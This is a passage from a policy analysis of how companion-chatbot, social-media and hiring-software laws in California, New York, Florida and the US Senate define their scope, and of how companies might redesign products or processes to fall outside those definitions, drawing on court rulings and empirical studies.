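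Those duties are much heavier. From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The assessment covers foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. By default, the chatbot may not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child may use it for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

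Operators must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behavior towards children. Some concern content, such as encouraging self-harm, while others concern the relationship, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The June draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed did not include these relationship rules. Two children's groups had asked for elements of New York's bill, and the committee staff suggested aligning the two bills.

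The assessment works like an outcome-based rule because the operator has to look for harm from any feature. But it applies only to products that meet the old definition.

An operator can also avoid most of SB 1119 by barring children. It must then determine users' ages by the law's method and publish a description of how it does this, but it needs no risk assessment or audit. The method relies mainly on an age signal that phones and computers will send to apps, based on what a parent entered when setting up the device. A 13-year-old using her mother's old phone may therefore appear to be an adult.

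Independent audits start by 2029 and recur every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most companies that make only companion apps. The audit section leaves unclear whether a subsidiary's revenue has to be added to its parent's, so a large company might try to qualify for the exemption by keeping its chatbot in a small subsidiary.

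SB 1119 may also leave children in California with neither SB 243's break reminders nor the new limits for the first half of 2027. The bill deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. It sets no later date for that deletion, and California statutes normally take effect on January 1.

### The GUARD Act and the developer's intent

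In October 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and colleagues introduced the *GUARD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill to ban AI companions for anyone under 18. The original bill defined a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic conversation. Gluck and Fryc describe such definitions as depending on whether the developer designed or marketed the product to simulate a relationship.

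Without changing the software, a company can respond to such a test by renaming its companion a "conversation practice tool", taking the word "friend" out of its advertisements and telling its engineers to stop using it in design documents. If the test covers design or marketing, changing the advertisements alone doesn't exempt the product, but it removes the easiest evidence of the designers' intent. The government would then have to infer that intent from training data, internal messages or the chatbot's behaviour.

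The word "facilitate" makes it harder for a company to escape the definition by relabelling its product, because a chatbot that readily plays a girlfriend on request arguably facilitates companionship whatever it is called. EFF, a digital rights group, was alarmed by the same word and warned that the definition would easily cover general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. A definition can be both too broad and open to relabelling. A test of intent can catch a company that wrote candidly about its users' loneliness but miss a competitor with the same product whose lawyers were more careful about what it put in writing.

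The Senate Judiciary Committee evidently saw a problem with the definition, because it replaced it. The committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The substitute text no longer mentions design. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction in any of these ways:

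- it persistently responds with affection or attachment to the user
- it engages in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures
- it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

Companies can't avoid this version of the definition by relabelling their products. Because the definition joins its features with "or", any one of them is enough. A companion app would have to give up affection, confidences and characters to fall outside it, and would lose most of what it sells.

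Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* objects that an assistant would become a companion as soon as a teenager typed that she'd had a bad day. This leaves out the requirement that the chatbot simulate a relationship or an emotional interaction. But one sympathetic answer might meet that requirement, so the objection is mostly sound. A cautious company could have its assistant refuse to discuss feelings with anyone it hasn't verified as an adult. This would keep the assistant outside the definition, but it would also turn away some teenagers who need help.

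The bill is not law. It went onto the Senate calendar in May 2026 and does not appear to have had a floor vote. The House version has the original "is designed to" wording. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that supporters of online safety bills were still hoping in November to pass them through the annual defense bill.

### New York's list of banned features

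New York's second companion law, S9051B, adds Article 48 to the General Business Law. The governor signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs".

This is still a conjunctive test, since a product must be generative, conversational and adaptive to be covered. But an operator that removed any one of these features would no longer have a chatbot, so requiring all three does little to weaken the definition.

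The bigger change is that Article 48 makes it unlawful to provide a minor with "one or more" of the features on the longer list. In Article 47, the 2025 law, the listed behaviors determine whether a product is regulated at all.

| | Article 47 (2025) | Article 48 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one listed feature | all duties end | the bans on the other features remain |
| Emotional prompts | questions only | questions or other content about the user's emotions |
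| Exemption for work and research tools | "primarily designed and marketed" for that purpose | offered solely for that purpose and unable to discuss anything else |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day | $25,000 per violation |

The list in the New York State Senate text has twelve entries, including suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions, implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. In the earlier example, a chatbot tells a user that it has been thinking about her father in the hospital. The remark falls outside Article 47 because it isn't a question. But if the user is a minor, it arguably breaks three prohibitions in Article 48 by using personal information from an earlier session, implying a personal relationship and suggesting that the chatbot worries as a person would.

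The ban on using old information covers anything the user revealed more than twelve hours ago, or in a previous session, about their health, well-being or other personal matters. An operator therefore can't avoid the ban by keeping one session open for a month or by starting a new one every hour.

Designers may still be able to avoid the ban. It applies to information "acquired from the user", so it may not cover facts that a company buys or receives from a parent. An app could also save a summary on the user's phone and invite her to send it back with one tap at each login, so that the information would count as new. The ban also has a drawback for safety, because it contains no exception for remembering that a user talked about suicide yesterday in order to respond carefully today. The limit on memory in California's SB 1119 does exempt information needed for the child's safety.

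One of the twelve entries is a residual clause that lets the attorney general add, by regulation, any other design feature that simulates companionship or is deceptive as to minors. If operators find a substitute for the banned features, the attorney general can ban it without new legislation, so an operator deciding whether to build one has to consider that it may soon be banned. But writing a regulation takes time, and an operator could challenge it in court as going beyond those two categories.

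Article 48 also has an anti-avoidance rule, but it covers how companies are structured and doesn't stop an operator from redesigning its chatbot to avoid the law. For example, a parent company might put its chatbot in a subsidiary with no assets so that nobody can collect the penalties. If the group did this to purposely and unreasonably avoid liability, and the structure would frustrate recovery of the penalties, a court must hold the affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, meaning that the state can collect the whole sum from any of them.

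### Age checks, flattery and other remaining exits

The simplest way to keep the banned features is to offer them only to adults. An operator must first use an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor, and a user's unsupported claim to be 18 does not count. Until the state's regulations on age checks apply, the method must reasonably guard against circumvention, and the operator must offer at least one alternative that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

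A "covered minor" is a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor. Suppose 100,000 minors try to pass as adults and a reasonable age check wrongly accepts 8% of them. The operator can apparently give those 8,000 minors the full companion lawfully, unless it learns their ages in some other way. It therefore has a commercial reason to choose the most lenient check that still counts as reasonable, and to avoid checking later conversations for signs that a user is a minor.

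Article 48 doesn't define "flattery". "Great question" is probably flattery, but "Your second proof is correct and shorter than mine" may simply be accurate. An operator could remove compliments and keep constant agreement, though the ban also names sycophancy. It could also replace both with rapt attention, which the entry doesn't mention. California's June draft tied sycophancy to validating users to increase engagement. The enacted SB 1119 instead forbids praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context, which at least allows for a deserved compliment.

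Operators would probably fight harder to keep flattery than to keep emotional questions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. One conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair a conflict, and users came to trust such models more. If these findings hold, flattery causes some of the harm itself rather than being a proxy for it. It also makes the product attractive, which gives operators a reason to keep it.

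The text also bans "design features" that produce the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction. An operator sued over one compliment will argue that a random output isn't a design feature. The attorney general can reply that "at any point" was meant to cover rare outputs too. The outcome matters because no developer can guarantee that a generative model will never flatter anyone.

### What broad definitions cost

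Article 48 is broad enough that it could cover ordinary products. A tutoring program that calls itself "your tutor" implies a professional relationship, and one that states a preference for a student's second draft offers something close to a personal opinion. The exemption for research and technical help might apply, but only if the program is *unable* to respond on other topics. Developers can train a model to decline such topics, but a determined teenager can often get it to respond anyway.

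*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans, and risk cutting children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Age checks also affect adults. EFF notes that the revised GUARD Act ties verification to a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank.

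Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025 over a similar concern. The bill would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom thought this might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because it is hard to show that a language model could not foreseeably behave in these ways.

Legislators can use a broad definition that is hard to escape when the duties are light for products they didn't mean to cover. If SB 243 covers the hotel concierge by mistake, the hotel has to add some notices and a crisis protocol. Under the GUARD Act, every teenager would lose access to a homework assistant covered by mistake.

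### Character.AI's switch to stories

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, after several lawsuits, including one over a 14-year-old's suicide. The next month it introduced Stories for minors, a format in which users pick characters and a genre, then make choices that steer the plot.

This was not a design-around in the usual sense, because neither New York's Article 47 nor SB 243 required the company to exclude minors, and complying with either would have cost far less than giving up their conversations. But the new format's legal status differs from law to law. A story about invented characters involves little dialogue on matters personal to the user, so Article 47 probably doesn't cover it, and it might fit SB 243's exemption for video games. Article 48 has no such exemption, and if a model writes each scene in response to the user's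 choices, the responses are ongoing and adaptive. Whether a story violates Article 48 could then depend on whether a narrator describes a human character or the chatbot speaks as one.

The change probably removed some of the harm. In the British trial, conversations on emotional and personal topics made people more reliant on the chatbot and more willing to disclose private matters. A teenager choosing between plot options can't confide in a character in the same way, and the character can't encourage her in a plan to hurt herself. But the trial studied adults, and it compared emotional and personal conversations with political ones, not with fiction.

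Other parts of the appeal survive. The user can still spend the evening with a favorite character, and an unfinished plot gives her a reason to come back. In the experiment on farewells by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longest when the reply hinted that there was more to hear, which is also how a cliffhanger works. Teenagers who wanted conversation may have moved to other products. About half of teens report using companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and general assistants remained available to them. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how the affected users fared before and after the change, so the share of the harm that moved to other products is unknown.

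## Social media laws that turn on addictive features

Florida's legislature was more explicit than New York's or California's about which product features it thought held children's attention. Its 2024 social media law, HB 3, lists five "addictive features". The law bars children under 14 from having accounts on the platforms it covers and requires a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds.

The Florida Senate's *Social media use for minors* (2024) gives the definition. A website or app is a social media platform only if it "satisfies each of the following criteria":

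1. It lets users upload content or view other users' content or activity.
2. At least 10% of its daily active users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more on it on the days they use it.
3. It uses algorithms that analyze user data, or information on users, to select content for users.
4. It has any of five features: infinite scrolling, push notifications about the user's account, counts of likes or shares, autoplay video, or live-streaming.

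A covered platform must also close children's existing accounts, including those it classes as probably belonging to a child when it targets advertising. The state can collect up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation, and a court can award a child up to $10,000.

The four conditions form a conjunctive test, and the fourth contains a disjunctive test. A designer can leave by failing any one condition, but can fail the fourth only by dropping all five features:

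exit cost = min(content, usage, algorithm, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅)

### The price of each exit

Giving up user content would turn Instagram into a streaming service, so no social media company is likely to leave that way.

Several of the five features have close substitutes. A feed can end after 50 posts, with a button that opens the next page. The clause on counts covers reactions, shares and reposts, so a platform could display views or followers instead. A video that waits for a tap isn't autoplay. Notifications would be harder to replace, because the clause on them covers alerts about any "specific activities or events related to the user's account". Read literally, this wording includes a push alert about a suspicious login, the kind of warning that Facebook sent Noah Duguid by text.

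A platform that stopped selecting content by algorithm could keep all five features, but it is unclear what would count as stopping. A chronological feed uses the list of accounts the user follows, which is arguably "information on users". A feed ranked by popularity uses likes and viewing times, which are arguably user data too. If a court read the phrase that broadly, a platform would have to show everyone the same posts in order of arrival, or hire editors to choose them. On a narrower reading, a chronological feed would be enough.

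The usage condition is a different kind of condition because it measures a result. If a platform brought all its young users below two hours a day, the law would no longer cover it, and it would have done roughly what the legislature wanted. It could do this with a daily time limit, a less engaging feed or any other method that worked.

But the condition counts how many children average more than two hours a day, and a platform can lower that number while changing little else. Suppose a platform has a million daily active users under 16, and 110,000 of them average more than two hours. That is 11%, so the condition is met. If the 15,000 closest to two hours each spend ten minutes less a day, the share falls to 9.5%. If the original 110,000 averaged three hours, their total time has fallen by less than 1%, and the children who spent six hours a day still do.

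A platform could even get below 10% by attracting more children. "Daily active users" are people who used the service on at least 80% of days in the past year. If the same platform persuaded another 110,000 children to open the app for a minute a day, perhaps by rewarding unbroken streaks, heavy users would make up 9.9% of daily active users. Locking children out every weekend could also remove heavy users from the count, because a child who uses the app only on weekdays uses it on about 71% of days and isn't a daily active user, however long she spends on it.

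Two details make it slower and harder for a platform to avoid the definition this way. The definition counts users across the United States, so a platform can't lower its share by changing the product only in Florida. It also looks back over 12 months, or one month for a new service, so an established platform would have to keep use down for some time before it could rely on the lower share.

Courthouse News' *11th Circuit renews scrutiny over Florida's social media ban for minors* reports that Judge Robert Luck questioned the law's cutoff at oral argument, telling the state's lawyer that sites at 9% were "perfectly fine, yet have the same harms".

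### A version for children

The easiest way for a platform to avoid the law may depend on whether removing the features only from children's accounts is enough. Mark Walker, the federal trial judge who first heard the challenge to HB 3, thought it was not. He read the law to mean that a platform offering young users accounts without any of the five features would still have to turn them away if adults had those features.

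A panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, disagreed in November 2025. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, Judge Branch (2025) wrote that a version of a platform available to children and teenagers without the listed features would fall outside the definition. She added that even if Walker's reading were possible, the court would presume that the legislature had not intended it, because it raised serious constitutional doubts.

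The choice of reading greatly affects what a platform must give up to fall outside the definition. Under Walker's reading, it has to give up autoplay for every adult it serves, while under Branch's it gives up autoplay only for an age group it would otherwise lose. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a children's version that kept autoplay but had no personalized selection, although the panel discussed only the five features.

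Luck also raised the possibility that platforms could stop giving accounts to anyone aged 16 or under and "do everything else the same". Children would keep watching without logging in. Jeffrey DeSousa, for the state, answered that features such as push notifications depend on having an account. Luck replied that sites also collect information through cookies, and that he received tailored advertisements even though he didn't belong to any social media site.

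HB 3's definition of an account holder may already cover people who never signed up. It includes a Florida resident whom the platform identifies "by a unique identifier" while that person uses it, and many cookies identify people this way. Under another clause, a platform that lets an account holder use it has entered into a contract with that person. Together, the two clauses could forbid a platform from tracking a 12-year-old who never created an account. But Branch treated the ability to use social media without an account as a reason to think the law was narrow, so a state lawyer who argued for the wide reading would weaken that defense of the law.

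### Why narrow scope helped in court

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade groups whose members include Meta and Snap, sued in October 2024, arguing that HB 3 violated the First Amendment's free speech protections. In its amended complaint, CCIA (2025) said it was "not obvious" what the law protected minors from, since the law did not single out dangerous content or the channels that predators tend to use.

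Walker granted a preliminary injunction on June 3, 2025. MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions* quotes his view that "Youth are people, not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents." He also doubted the usage condition, because children who spend two hours a day on a site may simply want to join the discussion there.

On November 25, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit voted 2–1 to suspend the injunction against Florida's HB 3 during the appeal. A different panel vacated the injunction 3–0 on October 14, 2026. According to The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social* (2026), the judges held that HB 3 probably "doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary" to protect minors from social media addiction. Florida can now enforce the law, but the case returns to the trial court in Tallahassee because the ruling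 addressed only who was likely to win.

The feature list made Florida's law, HB 3, content-neutral. If a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. HB 3 refers to scrolling and autoplay and has no exemptions for news, sports or entertainment. The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) quotes Judge Kevin Newsom's opinion in the October ruling: "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3."

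The comparison with other states supports this. Branch listed seven decisions in which trial courts had blocked social media laws in Mississippi, Ohio, Texas, Utah, California, Arkansas and Georgia. She wrote that in each case the court had found the restrictions content-based and applied strict scrutiny.

The conditions also helped the state show that it wasn't restricting too much speech. Branch pointed out that HB 3 doesn't cover 16- and 17-year-olds and applies only to platforms that have addictive features and that young people use heavily. The October panel relied on the same facts, noting that the law reaches platforms "that use both algorithms and one of several addictive features".

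Florida defended HB 3 by arguing that platforms could avoid the law by dropping the features it covers. The Florida Attorney General's *Appellant's Initial Brief* (2025) describes the restriction as applying if a platform "chooses to use the features" and exposes children to them for hours each day. DeSousa told the judges that if platforms stopped using the features, "our law does not apply". Branch did not accept the state's further argument that HB 3 therefore raised no First Amendment question, but she counted the availability of platforms without the features in the law's favor when she considered tailoring.

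The trade groups objected that the law was underinclusive because it doesn't cover Disney+ and Hulu, which have many of the same features. Branch answered that such services fall outside the definition if users can't upload content or see what other users post or do. She wrote that this exclusion reflected how much of the problem Florida had chosen to address and did not make the law content-based. It also did not make the law fail intermediate scrutiny, which is meant to catch laws that restrict too much speech, because a government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop".

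Judge Robin Rosenbaum, dissenting, drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. She reasoned that autoplay, if harmful, is also harmful on Hulu, so a law that exempts Hulu looks aimed at social speech. She regarded the user-content condition as a proxy for that subject matter. She also found the law far too broad because, under Florida's regulations, a platform that wants protection from a charge of willfully disregarding a child's age must check the age of every user, including adults.

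Rosenbaum's point about Hulu has some merit as a description of the harm, but the majority's answer is more conventional law. That answer gives drafters a reason to add conditions, because each one they join with "and" makes a statute easier to defend as narrow. Each one may also make the statute easier to avoid. HB 3's usage condition probably helped save the law, but a few minutes of use can decide whether a platform meets it.

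A law can also survive a challenge without a narrow list of features. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) describes a ruling that the same three judges issued a day later. Georgia's law makes covered platforms verify all users' ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. The judges let it stand because NetChoice had not supplied enough information about which sites and activities the law covered. They did not decide that the law was well tailored, so comparing the two rulings can't show how much HB 3's extra conditions helped it in court.

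HB 3 also provides that if a court blocks the parental-consent rule for 14- and 15-year-olds, a complete ban on accounts for that age group takes its place, so opponents who defeat only the consent rule would face a stricter one.

### The case against Snap

In April 2025 Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued Snap, which owns Snapchat, in state court to enforce HB 3. He accused the company of using features that addict children and of opening accounts for children 13 and younger. His brief in the trade groups' appeal described an unnamed platform, evidently Snap, as "openly violating HB3".

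Snap moved the suit to federal court, arguing that it ran advertising campaigns for federal agencies, including one to warn teenagers about human trafficking. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to order the company to comply, finding that HB 3 probably violated constitutional rights. The Eleventh Circuit also vacated that decision on October 14, 2026, and sent the case back to the state court.

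At the oral argument, Snap's lawyer, Katherine Wellington, challenged the law as content-based. She said that teenagers talking about their everyday lives were a category of content, which Newsom plainly found hard to follow. In the exchanges that Courthouse News reports, she did not argue that Snapchat falls outside the definition.

Snapchat would have difficulty qualifying for the exception for messaging services, although many people use it mainly to message friends. The exception covers only services whose "exclusive function" is e-mail or direct messaging between a sender and chosen recipients, and Snapchat also shows public videos. Snap could move its messaging into a separate app, which might then be exempt even if it sent notifications all day.

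The state may find the usage condition harder to prove. Snap holds the records of who used the app and for how long, and children who gave false birth dates may not appear in them as children. Uthmeier's office can subpoena the records, but it will still have to decide how to count young users whose ages Snap doesn't know. The state court could be the first to apply the 10% calculation to an actual product.

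No platform appears to have announced a redesign to escape HB 3. This is weak evidence about whether redesigning is attractive, because Florida could not enforce the contested provisions for nearly six months in 2025 and the companies had reason to hope the courts would strike them down. Shortly before the oral argument, Uthmeier wrote that "The time for negotiations is over" and promised more lawsuits within a month. Now that the injunction is gone, companies have more reason to consider offering a version without the listed features.

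### California and New York ask for the redesign

A legislature that expects companies to remove features can make removal a legal duty. California's AB 1709 does this by requiring platforms to either remove addictive features for users under 16 or exclude those users. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, along with other laws on children's use of social media and chatbots (Austin, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*).

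Under Branch's reading of HB 3, platforms in Florida have a similar choice for children under 14. But AB 1709 presents the redesign as compliance, while a Florida platform can also avoid the law in other ways. It can keep autoplay and infinite scrolling for a 12-year-old if it stops selecting content by algorithm, or if enough of its young users spend just under two hours a day on it. When a law requires companies to remove listed features, avoiding it depends on how close a substitute they can find that isn't listed. For example, a video that starts when the user's thumb pauses on it might hold her attention as well as one that starts by itself.

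California's approach also depends on age checks, because a platform can't give under-16s a different product without finding out which users are under 16. EFF objected to the GUARD Act on the grounds that verifying age means verifying adults' identities too. That objection applies at least as strongly here, because far more adults use social media than companion chatbots. A platform could avoid the checks by removing the features for everyone, but it would lose any revenue those features bring in from adults.

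New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 focuses on one feature, the "addictive feed," which it defines as a feed that recommends, selects or prioritizes posts by other users based on information associated with the user or the user's device. A platform for which such feeds are a significant part of the service needs a parent's consent to show them to anyone under 18 or to send minors notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. The feed rules take effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final regulations. She published a draft in September 2025.

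The Act exempts posts from accounts the user follows, search results and private messages. A teenager can therefore keep her account and see her friends' posts in chronological order.

| | Florida HB 3 | California AB 1709 | New York SAFE for Kids Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | under 14; 14–15 without parental consent | under 16 | under 18 without parental consent |
| What the platform must do | refuse and close accounts | remove addictive features or exclude the users | stop personalizing the feed |
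| Autoplay in a chronological feed | possibly lawful, if the feed doesn't count as selecting content from user data | depends on the features the law lists | lawful |

A platform can fall outside New York's definition by ranking posts by popularity and showing every teenager the same ones, because the ranking then uses no information about the individual user. The legislature more or less intended this. The platform can also keep endless scrolling, autoplay and like counts. TikTok already offers users in Europe a feed of locally and globally popular videos in place of its personalized one. Whether this would be compliance or avoidance depends on how much of a feed's addictiveness to teenagers comes from personalization.

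### What happens when the features go

The largest public experiment on that question studied adults. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram to either the usual algorithmic feed or a reverse chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023).

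People with the chronological feed spent clearly less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the group with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time than the average American user, and the chronological group spent 37% more. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%. The chronological feed therefore cut time by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram.

Those reductions are large for one design change, but most of the use remained. People who lost Instagram's algorithm also shifted some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. A law that applied to every platform would leave fewer alternatives, so it might cut total use by more than the experiment suggests. However, the chronological group saw more political material and more from untrustworthy sources, though its members' political attitudes hardly changed.

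An earlier internal test at Facebook suggests that turning off feed ranking may increase the time people spend rather than reduce it. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in 2021 that a company researcher had almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Those users spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements. They also hid 50% more posts, so they evidently weren't enjoying the feed. A company judged by minutes of use could still have counted it as a success.

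Switching off an algorithm may not undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people onto the algorithm increased their engagement and shifted some of their political views to the right, but moving people off it did not shift those views back. One explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. A 15-year-old who loses her personalized feed under New York's law would likewise still follow the accounts that the feed had helped her find.

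None of these experiments tested a popularity-ranked feed, the substitute a platform would be most likely to choose. For a teenager who follows few accounts, it would probably hold attention better than a chronological feed, because it never runs out and its videos are already popular with other people. It would probably hold her attention less well than a feed personalized to her interests. So use could stay fairly high, but nobody appears to have published a trial measuring this in teenagers.

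There is less evidence on the other features, and some of it comes from products these laws don't cover. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) had some of 76 American Netflix users turn autoplay off. Those users watched less per day and in shorter sessions, which suggests that autoplay is a cause of heavy use and not merely a proxy for it. HB 3 doesn't cover Netflix, because viewers don't upload videos or watch one another's, so the company can still autoplay episodes for a 12-year-old.

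## Hiring software and the test of substantial assistance

Most laws on chatbots and social feeds apply based on what a product does. Whether New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates software that assesses job applicants, applies also depends on how heavily an employer relies on the product. The law may therefore apply to only one of two employers running the same model. An employer can move outside the law's scope without changing the software, by changing how its recruiters use the results or how it describes that use.

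The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Its official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lists three conditions, and a tool must meet all three: it uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI; it helps employers make employment decisions, which include screening as well as the final choice; and it "substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making".

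The department's implementing rule narrows the third condition. The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, tag or ranking, and the employer must do one of these things with it:

- rely on it alone, with no other factors considered
- give it more weight than any other criterion
- use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

A score that counts for 40% of a decision substantially assists it in ordinary English, but not under the rule if another factor also counts for 40%. Any one of the three uses is enough to meet the test, so an employer has to avoid all of them, but a single change to the hiring process can do that.

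An employer covered by Local Law 144 must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which divide the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's ratio is 0.7. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. The law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low ratio except publish it.

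Publishing the audit results may cost an employer more than the audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and notes that a federal or private discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring such a case.

### One employer's exit

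Suppose a company receives 400 applications for an analyst job in Manhattan. It licenses a model that scores every résumé from 0 to 100, and its recruiter interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants. The company relies on the score alone at this stage, so the law applies.

The company then adds a field to the recruiter's screen where she gives each applicant a mark from 0 to 100 for overall impression, and the software averages her mark with the model's score. The company now does none of the three things in the rule: the score has no more weight than the recruiter's mark, she has at least nominally considered all 400 people, and the company has no policy of letting the score overrule her.

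Even with equal weight, the recruiter can have much less influence than the model. If she only glances at each résumé, she may give almost everyone a mark near 70, while the model's scores range widely. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2 points for her marks and 20 for the model's scores, and her marks are unrelated to its scores. The model then accounts for 20² / (20² + 2²), or 99%, of the variation in the average. If both sets of numbers follow a bell curve, about 18 of the 20 people invited to interview would be the same as before. The model will probably have even more influence if she sees its score before giving her mark.

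An applicant mainly loses information. The city's law no longer entitles her to be told that a tool will assess her or which of her characteristics it will assess, and she can't look up how the tool treats people of her race and sex. She can still sue for discrimination or ask for a disability accommodation, but she may not know there is a tool to complain about. The model ranks her almost exactly as it did before, and the law never required the company to correct a biased model.

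The company could also split the model's output into a skills score and an experience score. If each counts for 33% and the recruiter's mark counts for 34%, neither score outweighs the recruiter's mark, although together they count for nearly twice as much. A regulator might reasonably treat the two scores as one output, but the rule doesn't provide for adding them together.

A third way to avoid the law comes earlier in the hiring process. The department's guidance exempts the use of a tool to scan a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people aren't yet candidates. An employer could rank 100,000 online profiles, invite the best 50 people to apply and have a recruiter read all 50 applications. The other 99,950 people would have no rights under the law.

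### Employers that shelved their audits

No company is known to have redesigned a companion chatbot or social media product to escape a legal definition. The evidence for hiring software is somewhat better. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* quoted Paul White, who audits workforce practices, as saying that several of his clients had put their audits aside after the city issued its final rule that April. The clients said they had enough human involvement. A lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, said that many companies were "reasonably taking the position" that their AI tools helped a lot but did not outweigh other factors.

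These accounts are secondhand and the companies are unnamed. Some of the companies may already have given human judgment real weight. If so, the rule worked as the department intended. But Kumarasamy also said that recruiters often won't manually review all the lowest-ranked applications. Another lawyer, K.C. Halm, thought that a tool that discards most of a pile and leaves 30 résumés for people to read is arguably making a decision on its own, in which case the law would apply to the employer. An employer that relies on human involvement to avoid the law therefore needs its recruiters to review every applicant, or at least needs to be able to claim that they do.

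Other companies discussed switching their tools off for New York City jobs. That also takes an employer outside the law's scope, but the model then has no influence on applicants for those jobs.

### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* tried to measure how many employers follow the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

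| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising a job in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising one there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The roughly 95% of employers that posted nothing weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tool, because it has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or because it sends notices by email. It may also be using a covered tool without having heard of the law, or hiding an unfavorable audit. The researchers list seven explanations and call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the employer is violating the law.

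Fleischer-Black cites an estimate that about 75% of large companies use these tools. If that held for the 267 employers with jobs in the city, about 200 of them used one. Fourteen posted an audit. The number of violators among the other 186 could be anything from none to all of them, depending on how much weight each employer gives to the tool's scores. That weight depends on internal settings and recruiters' habits, which no applicant or researcher can see.

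Employers' own answers are weak evidence that they use the definition to avoid the law. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but they may never have used hiring algorithms. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell students, so it probably overrepresents professional jobs.

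Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers did post were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry told interviewers that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with bad results have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published ratios probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

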